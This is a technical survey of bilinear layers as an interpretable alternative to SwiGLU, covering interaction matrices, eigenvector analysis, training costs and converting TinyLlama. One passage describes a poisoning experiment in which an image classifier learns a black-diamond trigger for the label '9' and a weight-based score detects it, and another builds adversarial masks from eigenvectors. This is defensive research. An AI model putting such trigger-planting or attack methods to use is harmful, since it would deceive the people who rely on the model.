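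*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduces BiLRP, a version of LRP that scores pairs of features to explain why a network rates two images or documents as similar. When the similarity is the dot product of two linear projections, it is a sum over pairs of features, one from each input, like the table of gate and value contributions. For deeper networks, BiLRP sends relevance backward between pairs of neurons. In networks with ReLUs and no biases, the pair scores add up to the similarity. Computing them directly would require a score for every pair of neurons in a layer, but BiLRP gets the same result by combining ordinary LRP passes, one for each coordinate of each input's final representation. Unlike an interaction matrix, the scores apply only to the two inputs they explain.

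### Biases, normalisation and depth

Without biases, a bilinear layer gives the same output for x and −x, so it cannot represent a simple linear relationship. Adding biases b and c gives

(g + b)·(u + c) = g·u + c·g + b·u + b·c

which has linear and constant terms too. Pearce and colleagues handle these by adding an extra input that always equals 1, with the biases as its weights. If we add a bias of 0.5 to the value in the running example, the output becomes 2·1.5 = 3 and the interaction matrix gains a third row and column. The formula x_i·(Bx)_i then gives 3.75 to x₁, −1.25 to x₂ and 0.5 to the constant input, which again matches half-splitting.

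RMSNorm does not change which pairs interact either, because it only divides the quadratic form by rms(r)², where r is the residual stream. The matrix keeps its eigenvectors and the relative sizes of its entries, and only the overall scale varies with the input.

Depth is a greater difficulty. In a model with only bilinear MLP layers, we can use each eigenvector of one layer as an output direction for the layer before it, as in the earlier paper by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg. They consider the method unlikely to be useful for very large models. The number of eigenvectors multiplies at every step, so with 300 coordinates, two layers already give up to 90,000 for each output. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) makes attention bilinear too, so that one tensor describes the whole network. It avoids building that tensor in full by storing it as a tree of smaller tensors that represent the separate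 layers.

### Why SwiGLU has no fixed interaction matrix

Since SiLU(g) = σ(g)·g, a SwiGLU hidden unit is

h = σ(g)·xᵀBx

At x = (1, 2), the quadratic form is 2 and σ(g) is 0.881, so h = 0.881·2 = 1.762. At x = (−1, −2), the quadratic form is still 2, but σ(g) falls to 0.119 and h to 0.238, because the sigmoid rescales the matrix by an amount that depends on the input.

For one input, we can hold σ(g) constant and multiply each entry of the table by 0.881. The row totals are then 3.08 and −1.32, the same scores that half-splitting and the identity rule give for SwiGLU. But this table no longer predicts removals exactly. Deleting the row and column of x₂ leaves 2.64, while the actual output without x₂ is 2.19, because removing x₂ also lowers σ(g).

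In a full layer, each hidden unit has its own sigmoid, so the eigenvectors can change as well as the scale. Take a layer that adds two units, one with x₁ in both branches and the other with x₂ in both:

y = σ(x₁)·x₁² + σ(x₂)·x₂²

At the input (2, −2), holding the sigmoids constant gives a matrix with 0.881 and 0.119 on its diagonal, so x₁ is the leading direction. At (−2, 2), the diagonal entries swap and x₂ becomes the leading direction. The corresponding bilinear layer has the same matrix for both inputs.

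Sharkey describes a similar problem in ordinary MLPs. He writes the activation function as a multiplier, which is the ratio that the modified gradient holds constant, and notes that we have to run the network to find it. For ReLU, this multiplier is 0 or 1, so a ReGLU layer has a fixed matrix for all inputs that open the same gates. *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) accordingly describes such layers as piecewise quadratic. In SwiGLU, the multiplier varies continuously, so no region of inputs has a fixed matrix.

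Part of a SwiGLU unit is nevertheless exactly quadratic. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) includes a proof that when both branches equal a single number x, the outputs for x and −x add up to x². The same algebra works for any gate and value without biases, because σ(g) + σ(−g) = 1. We can therefore write

h = ½·xᵀBx + ½·tanh(g/2)·xᵀBx

The first term has a fixed matrix, ½B, and the second changes sign when x does. In the example, the terms are 1 and 0.762.

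This split helps explain what a quadratic approximation of a SwiGLU layer can capture. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the quadratic function that best fits an MLP or gated layer, in the sense of minimizing average squared error over inputs assumed to be Gaussian. We can decompose the fitted function's interaction matrix into eigenvectors. In a small ungated network that classifies handwritten digits, such approximations explained over 95% of the output variance.

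If the assumed distribution is centred on zero, we can find the fitted matrix for a SwiGLU unit without their formulas, using another original derivation. The second term of h is then uncorrelated with every quadratic term, so the fitted matrix is exactly ½B. Summing the units, weighted by their output weights, gives half the matrix of the bilinear layer with the same weights, so the eigenvectors are the same. A linear part in the fit can recover some of the second term, but the rest is lost. The second term is 76% as large as the first when g = 2 and 96% as large when g = 4. Inputs with a non-zero mean generally change the fitted matrix, so the eigenvectors for SwiGLU depend on an assumption about the data as well as on the weights.

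## Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers: findings and costs

Each output of a bilinear layer has a fixed interaction matrix, unlike the outputs of a SwiGLU layer. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on what we can learn from these matrices in trained models and how much worse models perform when trained without the activation function.

### Image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each network had a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and one output direction per class. The researchers computed the interaction matrix for each class and projected its eigenvectors back onto the pixels, so that each eigenvector could be viewed as an image.

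For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors match the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. For clothing, the eigenvectors respond to edges such as the gap between trouser legs. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues kept ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of accuracy. Leading eigenvectors from different training runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. But MNIST is an easy task, so a simple structure there is weak evidence about harder tasks.

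The eigenvectors also show overfitting. Without regularisation, they put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs during training removed most of this pattern. In the earlier paper, noise at every layer also raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay shrank the many small eigenvalues but hardly changed the eigenvectors. The main text of the 2024 paper reports that noise reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but the measurements in its appendix show an increase.

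One test used a task with a known rule: a network must answer "true" if an image resembles one particular picture of a 1 or its negative, and "false" otherwise. Other researchers had worked out this rule from an ordinary network, but they needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the similarity to the target picture. A single eigenvector covers both the picture and its negative because the image's projection onto it is squared. The network needed biases to learn a proper threshold, and the method could not analyse the original network because it was not bilinear.

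They also used the eigenvectors to build adversarial masks, patterns that, when added to an image, make the network mistake other digits for a chosen one. An eigenvector for the digit 3 may overlap with eigenvectors for other digits, so adding it directly could raise several outputs at once. They therefore calculated a pattern that has a projection of 1 on the chosen eigenvector and 0 on the others in a set of ten, which requires no training or forward passes. The masks for 3 reduced accuracy much more than randomly shuffled versions of the same masks, even in a network trained with noise. In a network trained without noise, masks limited to the rarely used edge pixels also worked, so the overfitting visible in the weights affects what the network does.

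### Small language models

The earlier paper also analysed a one-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. For the word "swim", one positive eigenvector responded to aquatic animals and a negative one to rain, puddles and baths. Another eigenvector combined "love to" with putting on clothes, presumably because "swimsuit" starts with "swim". The interaction weights showed how the model predicts quotation marks. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights paired a verb of speech, such as "says", with a comma or colon.

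In deeper models, a word's output vector is a less useful direction for analyzing the middle layers. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP inputs and outputs of a six-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters and studied how the resulting features interact.

They describe in detail one circuit that they say they cherry-picked. Its output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. The largest interactions work like a logical AND between a feature for negation and one for negative sentiment. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation using only their two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 at large activations.

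A broader test covered many output features in this model and in two larger ones, which have 162 million and 335 million parameters and were trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector per feature, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two.

These figures are encouraging, but a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. They also include only inputs on which the feature was active, so they give little evidence about whether the eigenvectors predict when a feature is active.

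The result also depends heavily on how long the autoencoder trains. In the 335-million-parameter model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the output of the same MLP, each for twice as long as the last:

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Mean correlation with two eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
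| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The reconstruction error hardly changes, while the correlation more than triples. Pearce and colleagues suggest that this reflects a hidden transition as training nears convergence. Someone who judged the autoencoder only by its reconstruction error could stop training too early and conclude that the layer has no simple structure.

### The cost of training without an activation function

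Shazeer's 2020 tests included a bilinear layer. He trained encoder-decoder models of matched size to fill in missing spans of text. He then fine-tuned each model once on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language-understanding tasks, and on SQuAD. Lower is better for log-perplexity, and higher is better in the other columns.

| Layer | Log-perplexity | GLUE average | SuperGLUE average | SQuAD exact match |
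|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ungated | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| GLU | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 | 82.88 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 | 83.53 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 | 83.42 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 | 83.55 |

The bilinear layer achieves 71% of SwiGLU's improvement in log-perplexity over ReLU. The remaining gap of 0.012 makes its perplexity about 1.2% higher than SwiGLU's. The bilinear model scores best on SQuAD but below SwiGLU on the other two tasks, and Shazeer calls these results noisy. Most of the benefit of a gated layer in this experiment therefore seems to come from the multiplication rather than the activation function.

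Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear and SwiGLU layers in a six-layer TinyStories model with about 30 million parameters. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's final loss. With equal training time, the gap almost disappeared (1.337 for bilinear, 1.336 for SwiGLU) because the bilinear model processed more data in that time. They warn that a more efficient implementation, such as one that fuses several operations into a single GPU program, could change the equal-time result.

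It is unclear whether the performance loss stays this small in large models. In 2023, Sharkey noted that nobody had settled the question for models above roughly 120 million parameters, his estimate of the size Shazeer used. Pearce and colleagues say their results held at every size they tried, but they give losses only for the 30-million-parameter model. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) cites earlier work in describing bilinear transformers as comparable to standard ones on language tasks, but its own language model has only two layers. None of these papers compares matched models trained from scratch at a billion parameters or more. Muse Glimmer 30B, which uses SwiGLU, is about 90 times the size of the largest bilinear model Pearce and colleagues trained.

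Even a small loss of efficiency could be expensive at that scale. If the 6% difference held for a SwiGLU model trained on 3 trillion tokens, a bilinear version would need about 190 billion more tokens to match it.

### Converting TinyLlama

Fine-tuning an existing model avoids most of this cost. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, using a single GPU. The conversion relies on a version of the gate's activation function with an adjustable constant β:

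Swish_β(g) = g·σ(βg)

At β = 1 this is SiLU. At β = 0 the sigmoid always equals 0.5, so the gate becomes g/2 and the layer is bilinear, with a factor of one half that we can absorb into W_d.

With β included, the split of a hidden unit into a quadratic part and a remainder becomes

h = ½·xᵀBx + ½·tanh(βg/2)·xᵀBx

Lowering β shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged. In the running example, h falls from 1.762 at β = 1 to 1.462 at β = 0.5 and to 1 at β = 0. Fine-tuning has to adjust the weights to compensate for the missing term.

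In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues tried setting β to zero immediately and lowering it gradually over about 105 million tokens of web text. Both reached the same loss, so the gradual schedule brought no clear benefit. They then continued the bilinear training to 500 million tokens:

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original TinyLlama | None | 2.559 |
| SwiGLU, fine-tuned | 105 million | 2.294 |
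| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

The fair comparison for the bilinear model is the fine-tuned SwiGLU model. The bilinear model appears to beat the original only because the original was trained on a different mix of text. The gap between the bilinear and fine-tuned SwiGLU models falls from 0.156 to 0.060 as the bilinear model trains on more data. The bilinear model was still improving at 500 million tokens, while the fine-tuned SwiGLU model had stopped improving by 105 million.

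The 2024 paper used 400 million tokens, about 0.013% of the original training data. It lowered β to zero over the first 120 million and kept it there for the rest. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a SwiGLU model with the same additional training, so perplexity was about 5% higher. This gap was also still narrowing when training ended.

The gap of 0.05 doesn't quite support the earlier paper's claim that conversion reaches the loss expected from a bilinear model trained from scratch. It is three to four times the gaps of 0.012 and 0.016 found in the comparisons from scratch, although those used different data and much smaller models. Longer fine-tuning may remove the difference, but Pearce and colleagues have not shown that it does.

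More importantly, they report only the converted model's loss, not its performance on other tasks. They did not analyse its interaction matrices, so we do not know whether these have the low-rank structure found in the small models. They also warn that conversion may change the model's knowledge and circuits in ways they cannot predict. Even with a similar loss, the converted model may compute its answers differently, so an explanation of its weights may not apply to the original.

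### Why Sharkey proposed bilinear layers

Sharkey wanted to extend an existing mathematical framework for attention-only transformers to include MLPs, which contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. This aim is broader than explaining single outputs, and bilinear layers make it possible.

Sharkey also argues, more speculatively, that we might understand a bilinear layer even if it represents too many features to list and check. Some researchers suspect that the number of features a layer can represent grows exponentially with its number of neurons. Sharkey compares this to a computer program, which we can understand by reading its code even though it accepts too many inputs to test. Because a bilinear layer combines features only in pairs, we might be able to understand it through a small set of building blocks and the rules that combine them.

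He also hoped that researchers could compare circuits in different models without running them. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* does something close to this. It defines a similarity score between two bilinear networks that depends only on their weights and equals 1 exactly when their outputs are proportional on every input. In one experiment, the researchers took an image classifier and continued its training on data in which 10% of the images carried a small black diamond and the label "9". They used the score to detect the change and trace it to the output for 9, while measures based on ordinary images missed it. Because the method compares the network before and after the change, it would not find such a backdoor in a model with no clean version.

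### Limits and replies

Sharkey's argument is strongest for one layer. When layers are stacked, the degree of the polynomial doubles with each one. If a second layer squares the hidden unit of the running example, its output is

h² = 9x₁⁴ + 3x₁³x₂ − 2.75x₁²x₂² − 0.5x₁x₂³ + 0.25x₂⁴

With two stacked bilinear layers, every term in the output is a product of four inputs, so a table of input pairs can no longer describe the output. With L layers, the polynomial degree can reach 2^L, which is over 4 billion for 32 layers.

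Trained networks may use much less of this complexity than they could. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained a network with three bilinear layers to recognise photographed house numbers (the SVHN dataset), with about 85% accuracy. Their algorithm rewrites the layers in an orthogonal basis and drops the directions between layers that don't matter to the network's final output. It removed about 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy. Analysing each layer separately misses this structure. After the first bilinear layer, for example, a measure of the effective number of dimensions gave 166 when they analysed the layers separately and 3.3 when they analysed the whole network.

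In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight in the interaction matrices involved the constant input that stands in for a bias, so these layers were mostly linear. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace eigenvectors from the last layer back to the pixels, where the eigenvectors looked like digits.

The network was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than a ReLU network at every depth they tested, though they describe its accuracy as competitive. Their algorithm's running time grows with the fourth power of the layer width, so doubling the width makes it 16 times slower. They expect deeper models to contain interactions across several layers that will be harder to interpret.

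Replacing the MLPs leaves the softmax in attention and the normalisation steps, neither of which is a polynomial. Dooms and colleagues normalise by an average size measured during training rather than one computed for each input, and can fold that average into the neighbouring weights after training. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* replaces softmax by multiplying two linear attention patterns together. The output of this attention layer has degree five, because each pattern uses two inputs and the value uses one. A block with this attention layer and a bilinear MLP can therefore multiply the degree by ten. These changes allow exact analysis of the network but make it less like the models people use.

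TensorLens, a method covered in the survey by Tarasov and colleagues, instead keeps the standard architecture and writes the entire transformer, including softmax and normalisation, as a single tensor. But the tensor depends on the input, so it doesn't give a description that holds for every input, which is what makes bilinear layers attractive.

The dependence on a learned dictionary is harder to avoid. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their sparse autoencoders depend on a dataset. If the features are poor, even exact interaction weights between them explain little.

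Bilinear autoencoders are meant to improve the dictionary. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) gives each feature an interaction matrix W instead of a single direction, so that its activation is xᵀWx. One feature can then cover a curve or a cluster that would otherwise take several directions. The method works on the activations of existing models, so their architecture doesn't have to change.

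In tests on Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, autoencoder features that combine several directions reconstructed the activations better than features limited to one, in every layer tested. One feature responded to particular years, and another to references to the United States, with separate clusters for the parts of "U.S.". Autoencoders trained with different sparsity settings shared only 15–50% of their individual features, although their overall subspaces overlapped by more than 90% when the settings were similar. It would therefore be risky to treat any one of these features as a unit the model itself uses.

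Bilinear autoencoders also learn from activations, so they still depend on data. They describe how a model represents information, not how its MLPs compute it. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether removing a feature changes the model's output. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, lists tracing features through several layers and applying the method to larger models as future work.

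### Choosing between attribution and a bilinear model

To find out why an existing SwiGLU model gave a particular answer, it makes more sense to attribute that model's output with relevance propagation than to convert the model to bilinear layers. Relevance propagation needs no training, and some tests of its faithfulness on SwiGLU already exist. Conversion would require additional training and produce a different model.

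A bilinear model is more attractive to developers who control training and need to know how a layer behaves on all inputs, for example to check what changed between two versions of a model. Bilinear models appear to perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU models at sizes up to a few hundred million parameters. Developers planning a larger model should first train matched bilinear and SwiGLU models at several sizes to see whether the gap grows.

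Conversion is a reasonable compromise for research on models of about a billion parameters, provided the original stays available for comparison. A finding in the converted model is then a hypothesis about the original. Researchers can test it by making the same intervention in both models, such as replacing the word "not", and comparing the effects. They can also compare attributions, because half-splitting works in both models. If the attributions differ on which words matter for a prompt, the converted model's interaction matrices probably don't describe the original well.
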